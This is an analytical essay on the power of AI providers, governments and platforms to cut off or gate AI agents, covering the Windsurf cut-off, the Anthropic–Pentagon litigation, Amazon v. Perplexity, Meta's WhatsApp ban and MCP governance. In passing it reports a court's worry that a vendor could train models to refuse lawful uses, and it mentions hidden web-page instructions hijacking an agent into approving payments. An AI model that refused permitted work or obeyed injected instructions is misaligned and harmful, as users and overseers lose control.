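In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of the direct access that Windsurf, a coding tool with a built-in agent, had to its Claude 3.x models. Windsurf had less than a week's notice, according to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025). News had just come out that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, reportedly for $3 billion. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude 3.x access on Windsurf* (2025) quotes Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan as saying it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Kaplan also said Anthropic was short of compute.

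Other companies that hosted Claude gave Windsurf some capacity, but not enough. Windsurf stopped offering the models directly to free and trial users, who could still use them with their own API key. Neowin's *Anthropic cuts off Windsurf's Claude 3.x access* reports that Windsurf also cut its price for a rival model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, by a quarter.

By 16 July, about six weeks later, Windsurf's paying users had direct access to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4. By then OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf had collapsed, and Cognition, another maker of coding agents, had agreed to buy it instead. OpenAI's purchase was no longer an obstacle, so those six weeks don't measure how long Windsurf would have needed to replace Claude.

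*To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) calls this cut-off a kill switch used against a competitor, since Anthropic sells its own coding agent. It argues for neutrality rules that would forbid such cut-offs. In Anthropic's defence, Windsurf could still offer other companies' models, and few businesses would willingly supply a product that their main rival was about to own. But a start-up that builds on another company's model could lose access to it if one of that company's rivals plans to buy the start-up.

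On 25 September 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry because of how the unit had used them. In August, the Guardian and two Israeli outlets had reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's surveillance unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Smith said Microsoft doesn't provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and that its inquiry had relied on its own business records, not the customer's stored content.

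The announcement came seven weeks after the August story. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out of Microsoft's data centre within days of that story. If so, the delay probably meant that the unit lost little. Microsoft had learned from journalists what was happening on its own machines, because it had promised customers not to look. Microsoft's other work for the Israeli military continued.

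The third case is disputed. In February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss service. Microsoft said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. It also said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. It is unclear from public accounts who made the final decision.

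Khan found another email provider, but the court still did much of its office work on software from a country that was imposing sanctions on court staff. Later in 2025, the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany. If Khan had used an agent to read messages and draft replies, it would have lost access to his mailbox too.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

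The most important dispute so far began when Anthropic, a provider, wanted to limit how the US government used its model, Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The contract with the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

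In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address.

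On 24 February 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and within a week the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models from its systems. The Department of Homeland Security set up firewall blocks.

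A federal judge in California, Rita Lin, suspended the ban on 26 March. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the General Services Administration, which buys software for federal agencies, announced on 3 April, five weeks after the cut-off, that it was making Claude available again. As with Windsurf, access came back because the order changed, so the agencies' experience is weak evidence of how well they could have managed without Claude.

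The Pentagon's own ban rested on two laws, which is why two courts could reach different results. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 defines the risk more broadly, and only the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) can hear challenges under it.

On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She held that section 3252 was aimed at covert sabotage, which does not include openly insisting on a contract term. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The Pentagon had first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it couldn't, government lawyers argued that the company might "poison" a future version.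 Judge Lin replied that many software suppliers could slip something harmful into an update.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. The law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. The majority held that this requires no bad motive, since the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

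The majority also reasoned that Anthropic could influence the Pentagon's models without a kill switch. The Pentagon will eventually have to upgrade, and Anthropic shapes each new model's behaviour through training. A company that thinks some lawful uses are wrong could train the next version to refuse them. On this view, a vendor's influence over its model is a risk even if the vendor is honest and has no access to the copies already in use.

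The risk is real, because a refusal built into a model works even on a computer the vendor can't reach. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version before using it, which should catch an obvious refusal, though it might miss a rare one. But every company that trains models has the same influence, so the majority's reasoning gives the Pentagon grounds to exclude almost any AI supplier that sets limits on use and can enforce them.

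Judge Karen Henderson made a similar objection in dissent. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words in the statute, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it meant deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, agrees with the dissent in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

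The Pentagon's case is stronger than the February announcements suggest. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research, said that in a December 2025 meeting Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. An army can't plan an operation that might depend on such a call. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it.

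Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business. But Thayer thinks Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer also argues that voters can remove a president over how the army fights, but they cannot remove Anthropic's chief executive.

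Anthropic replies that the Pentagon could have bought another model. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch, and Hegseth said that other vendors had never raised such concerns. Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier. The government argued that ending the contract alone wouldn't have kept Claude out of other contractors' products, but Judge Lin pointed out that the Pentagon hadn't given this reason at the time and that ordinary procurement rules already deal with subcontractors.

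The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

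The label may be discouraging the use of Claude even where it doesn't legally apply. After the first rulings in spring, MeriTalk reported that defence contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could still use it elsewhere. Yet in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, published after the September decision, lawyers advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely. A cautious company may find dropping them easier than proving that no Claude output ever reached a military project.

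### Releasing a model to a chosen few

A provider can also withhold a model from most customers from the start. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic briefed senior officials before anyone outside the company could use the model, and later gave parts of the government access.

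A model that can find software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, but attackers have the advantage if both get it on the same day. A defender has to find the flaw, write a fix and persuade everyone to install it, while an attacker needs only one machine without the fix. For security, it therefore makes sense to let the people who maintain important software use the model first. But their head start lasts only until someone else releases a comparable model. If open-weight models caught up in about four months, as they usually do, there would be little time to repair old systems.

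When a provider restricts a model's release, it decides who is protected first. A large bank with access can check its own systems, while a small company that makes hospital software may have to wait and has no obvious way to appeal. The selected organisations also learn to use a powerful tool before their competitors do. The provider has the model first and can use it with the fewest outside checks.

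The provider also gains influence over governments that want access. By late April, according to news reports cited in the California case, the National Security Agency had started deploying Mythos. The agency is part of the Pentagon, which had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk the month before. Judge Lin took the government's interest in Mythos as a sign that its fear of Anthropic wasn't genuine. The government could want Anthropic's help finding bugs and still not trust its model in a weapons system, but it gave the court no evidence explaining the difference.

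### Export controls and market bans

Governments can use export controls to stop customers from getting AI chips in the first place. Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department has required a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. The requirement also covers chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, even if they never pass through the United States, because TSMC uses American technology to make them.

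A government largely loses control of an exported chip once it is delivered. Nvidia says its chips have no kill switch, so a chip already in Shenzhen would keep working even if the US government later banned its export. Export controls can therefore limit how many agents China can add, but they do little about the agents already running. The 2022 rules also didn't stop Chinese companies from renting chips in other countries, though the cloud provider can still cut those companies off and see how much computing they use.

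The United States has also used the controls for bargaining and revenue. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. By August it was willing to allow them in return for 15% of the revenue. In December, Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers for a 25% share. China has its own chokepoint in rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. It began requiring export licences for several of them in April 2025, and suspended later, stricter rules after a deal with Trump that autumn.

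The European Union's main power is over access to its market. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind that most agents use. The Commission can demand documents and test a model, including through its API. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the provider to reduce that risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

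The Commission can therefore observe as well as exclude, and observing is easier. Withdrawing a popular model would stop the agents of thousands of European businesses while their competitors elsewhere carried on. It would also do little about open-weight models that people had already downloaded. The process is likely to take far longer than cancelling an access key, because the provider has a right to be heard before the Commission fines it and can challenge the decision in court.

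The United States has taken a looser approach to overseeing the companies. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, criticises the accord that AI executives signed with Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord recommends internal controls and outside auditors, but the auditors report to each company's own board, and no public authority can impose a penalty. Yet the government had cut Anthropic off from its agencies within days. It has considerable power over AI companies as a customer and through export licensing, but much less through general rules set in advance.

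### When is a cut-off abuse?

Some cut-offs are plainly justified. If criminals are using a provider's agents to break into a hospital's network, the provider should cut off their access immediately, since advance notice would only help them. A provider should also immediately stop an agent that has malfunctioned and started deleting a company's files. Any rule against cut-offs has to allow them in cases like these.

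The urgency has to be real, though, and the two courts disagreed about whether it was real in Anthropic's case. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon could act first and hear Anthropic's objections afterwards, but Judge Lin found no urgency that justified skipping a hearing. The Pentagon had wanted Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency. A review within days of the cut-off would protect an innocent customer without making the provider wait while an attack continued.

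Whoever makes the decision may also have a conflict of interest. Pentagon regulations call for the under secretary for intelligence to assess a supply-chain risk. In Anthropic's case, the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract with the company at the time. Anthropic also had a conflict of interest when it cut off Windsurf, a customer that competed with its coding agent. These conflicts don't prove that either decision was wrong, but they are good reasons for someone else to check them.

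A cut-off that goes much further than its stated purpose is also suspect. Hegseth's February announcement, for example, would have stopped a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this. Microsoft, by contrast, disabled particular services for one military unit and left the rest of the contract alone.

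Anthropic's refusal to drop its two limits is harder to judge, because it was also a use of private power over a public body. How worrying that is depends on whether the government can turn to other suppliers. If every capable model came with the same restrictions, a few companies would in effect be deciding how the United States may fight. In 2026 other suppliers were willing to accept the Pentagon's terms, so Anthropic's refusal couldn't stop the Pentagon from going ahead. If agents take over the work of soldiers and officials, the companies that train the agents will have some of the remaining chances to refuse an order. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a company that refuses risks being labelled a threat to national security.

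## How operating systems, apps and websites decide which agents may act

An agent with a capable model, plenty of compute and a willing provider can still fail if an app or website blocks it. A gateway is an operating system, browser, app or website that agents must pass through to reach users or complete tasks. WhatsApp is a gateway to users, because people who use it throughout the day may never open a separate app for an agent. Amazon's shop is a gateway to tasks, because an agent can't buy anything there if Amazon blocks it.

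Many companies that own gateways also make agents. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) lists Google, Meta and Microsoft among the companies that have released personal agents for the general public since mid-2026. Each can therefore set terms for competitors that want to reach people through its products.

### How an owner can favour its own agent

Self-preferencing means a company favors its own product over competitors' products on its platform. The mildest form is default placement. For example, a phone maker can have a button on the side of the phone open its own agent, while anyone who wants a different agent has to know it exists, install it and give it permissions. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* describes how Meta built its assistant, Meta AI, into WhatsApp so users could start a chat with it from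 several points in the app.

The owner can also give its own agent more access to private data. If the email provider of the woman in Leeds made an agent, it could find the dates of her Lisbon trip in her inbox, while a competitor's agent might have to ask her. The Model Context Protocol doesn't require anyone to grant an agent's request for such data.

A platform's API terms can keep competitors out without naming them. The platform's owner might limit how many requests an outside agent can make, forbid it to complete purchases, or exclude a whole category of software. A fee can have the same effect. If the owner charges every agent 10 cents a message, the fees for its own agent stay within the company, while a competitor pays them to a rival.

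Finally, the owner can block an agent by technical means. A browser normally sends each website a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software making the request, and the site can reject requests from software the owner doesn't want. If an agent sends an ordinary browser's string, the site has to recognise the agent another way, such as by how it moves through the pages.

The European Union's Digital Markets Act already limits some of these practices. *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI* explains that owners of the largest operating systems must let users uninstall a pre-installed agent that isn't essential. The owners must also give other companies' agents the same access to the device's features that their own agents have.

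### The Open Markets Institute's count

The Open Markets Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, published in November 2026, argues that agents could concentrate market and political power in a few companies. The institute campaigns against monopolies, and the report recommends policies as well as describing the market.

Colville, who works for the institute, published a list of the products that five technology companies could tie to their AI assistants. Google has 29, including Android, Chrome, Gmail, Maps and YouTube. Microsoft has 18, including Windows, Word, Teams and LinkedIn. The list distinguishes products that steer users towards the company's own services from products that have private connections to the assistant or share data with it, though some can do both.

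The count is a better measure of how many places a company can reach its users than of how much power each place gives it. Google's Docs, Sheets and Slides count as three products, while Android counts as one, the same as the note-taking app Google Keep. The list also has a label for products with neither kind of tie, so being listed doesn't prove that a company uses a product to favour its assistant. But a start-up with a better agent may have no phone, browser or inbox of its own, and would then need access from companies it competes with.

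Colville worries that a dominant agent company could charge merchants excessive commissions, favour advertisers, and use what it knows about each customer to set personal prices. He accepts that these risks are lower when users can easily change agents. PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk* reports that a July 2026 advisory opinion from France's competition authority describes how a market of competing chatbots could narrow into something closer to a gateway. The opinion does not accuse any company of breaking the law.

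### Platform agents

An agent that can access every website may still not act in its user's interests. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) distinguishes intermediaries that represent one client, such as lawyers, from those that go back and forth between two sides, such as matchmakers. Intermediaries also differ in whose interests they serve and in how far they determine what the two sides can do.

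They use "platform agent" to mean an agent that is controlled by a platform company, or by a company that hopes to become one, and is designed to serve that company's interests. It sits between users and sellers and shapes what each can do. If the maker of the agent used by the woman in Leeds takes a commission from one hotel chain but not another, the maker has a reason to have the agent send her to the first, even though she may think of the agent as her representative.

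Kapoor and colleagues expect such agents to strengthen several powers that platforms already have. Targeted advertising relies on small statistical differences across millions of people, but an agent could have as much information about its user as a close friend does and use it to influence that person individually. Users would also check less for themselves. A guest who likes an Airbnb flat can sometimes arrange a second visit directly with the owner, but someone who leaves all bookings to an agent may never learn who the owner is. The agent's maker could also enforce its rules in advance by training the agent to refuse certain actions.

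They think platform agents are the most likely outcome unless someone intervenes. Platform companies already have users and data on how those users work, and they need to earn back the billions they have spent on AI. They can also buy or undercut challengers. Users would find it increasingly hard to switch agents (lock-in) as their current one learned their habits over several years, because a new agent would have to start from nothing.

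Part of this forecast has come true, since several large platforms have released personal agents. Researchers would need to test what those agents recommend and buy to find out whether they steer users badly. The argument also applies to the challengers. Kapoor and colleagues point out that OpenAI and xAI want to become platforms themselves, so a newcomer that beat Google might take over its commissions.

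### How much a gateway can charge

Those commissions depend mainly on how many customers a merchant would lose by refusing to pay. Suppose a merchant sells £1 million of goods a year at a 10% profit margin, and one agent gateway brings in £600,000 of those sales, and so £60,000 of the profit. If the merchant would lose all the gateway's sales by refusing its terms, it would pay up to £60,000 a year to stay, or 10% of those sales.

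Now suppose that 70% of those customers would still reach the merchant another way. Refusing would cost it only the other 30%, which is £180,000 of sales and £18,000 of profit. The most it will pay is £18,000, or 3% of the £600,000. In general,

highest fee = m × (1 − d)

where m is the merchant's margin and d is the share of the gateway's customers who would buy from the merchant anyway.

| Customers who would come anyway | Highest fee | Cost per year |
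|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | £60,000 |
| 20% | 8% | £48,000 |
| 70% | 3% | £18,000 |
| 90% | 1% | £6,000 |

The formula doesn't include the gateway's 60% share of the merchant's sales, so a gateway with a 5% share could charge the same rate if none of its customers would come another way. But the share determines how much profit the merchant loses at a given rate. With a 60% share, a 10% fee would cut the merchant's yearly profit from £100,000 to £40,000, and all the remaining profit would come from customers who didn't use the gateway.

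d also depends on what other merchants do. If one shoe shop refuses to pay, the agent can offer its customers another shop's shoes, and perhaps only 20% of them will go looking for the missing shop, so that shop will pay up to 8%. If every shoe shop refused, customers would have to find shoes without the agent, and d might rise to 70%. A gateway that negotiates with the shops one at a time could therefore charge them 8%, even though they would pay no more than 3% if they could all refuse together.

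The gateway's owner can also influence d by withholding customers' contact details from the merchant, so that fewer customers come back directly. Merchants may respond to high fees by raising prices, and if they charge everyone the same, people who never use an agent will pay part of the fee too.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon already runs one of these gateways, and an agent that shops there for its users could take over part of Amazon's role. Perplexity, an AI start-up, released its Comet browser in 2025 with an optional agent called the Assistant. Before the release, Amazon warned Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to access its store, and repeated the warning afterwards.

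Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have identified the Assistant and let Amazon block it. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after Amazon first blocked the Assistant.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. Under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Amazon had a helpful precedent in a 2016 case between Facebook and Power Ventures. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let Facebook shut out Power Ventures even though users had willingly shared their passwords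 with Power Ventures.

Perplexity argued that Amazon wanted to stifle competition, promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon had launched its own agents in 2025. Amazon called Perplexity's Comet "a textbook violation" of the law (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*).

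In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney indicated that the case was close but granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continued. She reasoned that Comet had permission from users, but not from Amazon, to enter the users' accounts. Pattison and colleagues had seen this standard forming. The Ninth Circuit soon suspended the injunction until it could hear Perplexity's appeal, so the ban had little or no time to take effect.

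At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that one way to see the case was that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity" and Perplexity then enters Amazon's computers. Stockopedia also quotes another judge, John Hinderaker, as saying the 1986 law was "not really built" to consider AI.

On 4 August the court vacated the injunction. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) began with the wording of the law, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. The Assistant is a tool, not a person, so the court had to decide whether Perplexity had used it to access Amazon's computers.

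Comet runs on the user's machine and requests a page from Amazon, as any browser would. The Assistant then takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The Supreme Court had held in 2021 that access means entering a computer system or part of one, so Smith concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had gained access, with the Assistant's help.

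Smith also reasoned that the hacking law is mainly a criminal statute, and that courts interpret unclear criminal laws in favour of the accused. If Perplexity had broken the law, prosecutors might be able to charge ordinary shoppers with helping. The Power Ventures precedent didn't settle the matter, because the judges in that case assumed without discussion that Power Ventures had accessed Facebook's computers, and concentrated on whether the access was authorised.

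On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. The August decision concerned only the temporary ban, and the lawsuit went back to the lower court.

### Where the agent runs

The same purchase could have a different legal result if the agent ran on its developer's machine. With ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's own machine would request the page from Amazon, so a court could more easily find that OpenAI had entered Amazon's system, and Power Ventures would be a closer precedent. The Ninth Circuit didn't decide that question. Smith also left open whether, on different facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant so closely that Perplexity itself entered Amazon's system.

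This gives companies a reason to move the part of the agent that opens pages and clicks buttons onto users' machines. But users would still depend on the provider's model, and Perplexity receives screenshots of what its users are looking at. Moving that part can therefore give a company a defence against Amazon while leaving it with most of the control it would have over a hosted agent.

Amazon still has other ways to keep agents out. Smith wrote that the ruling doesn't stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. Amazon could forbid customers to use agents and close the accounts of those who do, though punishing its own customers would be more awkward than suing Perplexity. The ruling also leaves Amazon free to detect and block the Assistant by technical means. It doesn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws.

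The Ninth Circuit considered only two statutes and one agent, so *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) goes too far in saying that retailers now face agents that no statute lets them bar. *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (Cooley, 2026) more carefully describes the decision as potentially giving AI developers some protection.

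### Meta's ban on other assistants in WhatsApp

Meta opened the WhatsApp for Business API, which connects companies' own systems to WhatsApp, to businesses of all sizes in May 2022. AI assistants soon began using it to chat with people. The competition scholar Thibault Schrepel (2026) gives their arrival dates in *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)*, based on the European Commission's published decision. Luzia, a small assistant company, arrived in April 2023, followed by Microsoft's Copilot in autumn 2024, ChatGPT in December 2024 and Perplexity in April 2025. From November 2024, Meta charged nothing for the replies these assistants sent to users.

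On 15 October 2025, Meta changed its terms to ban general-purpose AI assistants from WhatsApp's API. The ban applied immediately to new assistants and from 15 January 2026 to existing ones, leaving Meta AI as the only general-purpose assistant on WhatsApp. Italy's competition authority imposed temporary measures against the ban, and the European Commission opened its own investigation in December.

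On 4 March 2026, Meta let the assistants back in but began charging their makers for each message. Schrepel reports that the fee ranged from €0.0490 to €0.1323, depending on the country. A user who received ten replies a day would cost an assistant's maker between €14.70 and €39.69 a month, on top of the cost of running the model. A maker that earned €5 a month from each user would lose money at either rate. Teresa Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors".

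On 9 June, the Commission ordered Meta to restore the old terms, including free access, within five working days. The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. According to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), if Meta disobeys, it faces daily penalties and a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover. The Commission had used this emergency power only once before under its current rules, against the chip company Broadcom in 2019. It has provisionally found that Meta appears to dominate consumer messaging in Europe and to have abused that position.

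Ribera argued that the market could tip towards one company before a normal investigation finished. This is a fair reason for a temporary order, since an assistant that loses its users for three years may shut down before a final ruling can help it. Half of the companies that complained were American, which counts against the idea that the Commission was only protecting European firms.

Meta objected that the Commission was letting OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free, and complained of "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta also argued that assistants didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressure justified excluding them, and that its fee had restored meaningful access. The Commission rejected all three arguments in its full decision, published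 on 20 October (MLex, *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*).

Under the Bronner judgment of 1998, a dominant company that refuses to share its infrastructure with a competitor generally breaks the law only if the infrastructure is indispensable. WhatsApp might well not be indispensable to AI assistants, because people can also use ChatGPT in its own app. But in its *Android Auto* judgment of February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that infrastructure doesn't have to be indispensable if the company developed it for others to use. The Commission put WhatsApp in that category because Meta had built the API for other businesses and let them use it.

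Schrepel analysed 676 Commission decisions and found no other that relied on *Android Auto*. He also found no precedent for a price of zero in an order of this kind, and notes that the Meta decision doesn't specify what fee would be lawful. Meta therefore has a serious case on appeal. Its lawyers, Slaughter and May, say it appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026.

In the Amazon case, the American judges had to decide who had entered a computer, so Amazon's share of online shopping did not matter. The European WhatsApp case depends on Meta's dominance, so a small messaging company could probably have banned every assistant without breaking the same rule.

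### Good and bad reasons to refuse an agent

Gateways have good reasons to keep some agents out. An agent with access to everything on a phone could read a bank's security codes and approve a payment, and a thief might trick it into doing so with instructions hidden in a web page. The think-tank paper *The DMA Compliance Trap* (Năsulea and Năsulea, 2026) objects on security grounds to the Commission's plan to make Google open Android's AI features to competitors. The Commission still issued binding measures in July 2026, according to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*.

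The owner's own agent could fall for the same trick, however. A security rule is more convincing when the owner also applies it to its own agent and has evidence to support it. Amazon offered little evidence. Only one of the security risks in its expert's statement involved a shopping website, and that site wasn't Amazon. Perplexity argued that it had dealt with the risks and that the expert hadn't been able to reproduce them fully. Smith called Amazon's argument weak, but that doesn't prove that shopping agents are safe. The Open Markets Institute has suggested that a neutral body set security standards, so that a platform couldn't use safety as an excuse to exclude a competitor.

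Fraud gives websites a better argument against agents that don't identify themselves. A shop has to be suspicious of a customer's agent if it can't distinguish it from a thief's program, and Perplexity made them harder to distinguish by declining to identify the Assistant. But identifying it would have let Amazon block it. As long as websites can block any agent they recognise, an agent that identifies itself may do worse than one that doesn't. A shop that mainly wanted to prevent fraud could promise to admit agents that identify themselves and meet published conditions.

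Server load can also be a real problem. An agent comparing prices might open hundreds of pages where a person would open ten, and the website pays to serve them all even if nobody buys anything. A limit on requests, or a charge that covers the cost, would deal with this directly. Meta's ban fit this problem poorly because it excluded companies by type rather than by how many messages they sent, so an online travel agent could still send messages through the same API.

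An owner's right to set terms is strongest where customers have other options, as a hotel's customers usually do. Owners also need some freedom to change their minds. The Commission held that once a dominant company has voluntarily opened a platform of this kind, it can't argue that continued access would weaken its incentive to invest. A company that expects this may keep its next platform closed from the start, or charge for access from the first day. But the companies that used WhatsApp had also invested, and Luzia had been on it for two and a half years when Meta announced the ban.

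## Who writes the rules by which agents connect and identify themselves

Even when a website admits agents, they need a standard way to make requests, prove who they are and pay. Companies set these standards in protocols, which are shared rules for exchanging messages between programs. The most widely used protocol for agents is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anyone can use it for free, and no company owns it the way Meta owns WhatsApp, but a few people have far more say than others over what goes into the next version.

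### One exchange, step by step

Suppose the hotel in Lisbon runs an MCP server, a program that lets agents use the hotel's booking system. The part of the Leeds woman's agent that communicates with servers is called the client. A booking takes four messages.

| Message | In the Lisbon booking | What the rules settle |
|---|---|---|
| The client asks what tools the server offers | "What can you do?" | Identity: whether the server answers a client it doesn't know |
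| The server sends descriptions | One tool searches for rooms, another books them and needs dates and a name | Data flow: what the hotel can ask for |
| The client requests an action | Book a double room for two nights in her name | Permission: what she has allowed, and whether she must approve this step |
| The server returns the result | A confirmation number | Data flow: what goes back to the model, and so to its provider |

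The model chooses a tool by reading descriptions that the servers' owners wrote, so a description works a little like an advertisement. To authorize her agent, the woman would typically sign in to the hotel's website, which would then give the agent a token, a string of characters that proves she has allowed certain actions. If a standard offered only one permission covering her whole account, she couldn't let the agent see her bookings without also letting it cancel them.

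Gamba and colleagues point out that the protocol's specification and default settings, not any statute, determine what counts as a tool and which data may flow with whose authorisation. The EU's AI Act doesn't use the term "agentic systems", and the technical standards due in 2027 will have to work with whatever rules the protocol has already set.

MCP leaves open which servers an agent may contact. The provider of a hosted agent decides, so a hotel could follow the protocol perfectly and still be unreachable by a popular agent.

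### From Anthropic's format to an industry standard

Before there was a shared protocol, developers had to build a separate connection between each agent and each service, so connecting five agents to 200 services could take 1,000 connections. With a shared protocol, developers add support for it once to each agent and each service, for a total of 205 implementations.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted MCP within months of its release in November 2024. Soria Parra (2025), in *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation*, reported 10,000 active servers and more than 97 million monthly downloads of the software kits for building with MCP. Downloads overstate the number of users, because automated systems fetch the same kit repeatedly. Support from ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, which all compete with Anthropic's Claude, is better evidence of MCP's success.

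On 9 December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which it co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The foundation is a fund within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source software. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for instructing coding agents, and Block contributed an agent called goose.

The engineers who maintain MCP published a major revision on 28 July 2026. Previously, a client and server began with a handshake, and the server kept a record of the client for the rest of the session. Now each request carries everything the server needs, so any of a company's machines can answer it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* calls the new version a break with the earlier standard that especially affects services running on many machines. Developers whose servers relied on sessions had to redesign those servers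 or stay on an older version. The maintainers had a good technical reason for the change, but it created work for many people who had no vote on it.

### Who sits on the board, and who decides

The Agentic AI Foundation's governing board controls the foundation's budget, recruits members and approves new projects. A company's influence over the board depends on its membership tier, as the foundation's price list shows. The dues below are for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation.

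| Tier | Dues | Place on the board |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat |
| Gold | $200,000 | May nominate someone for a shared, elected seat |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | No guaranteed or shared seat |
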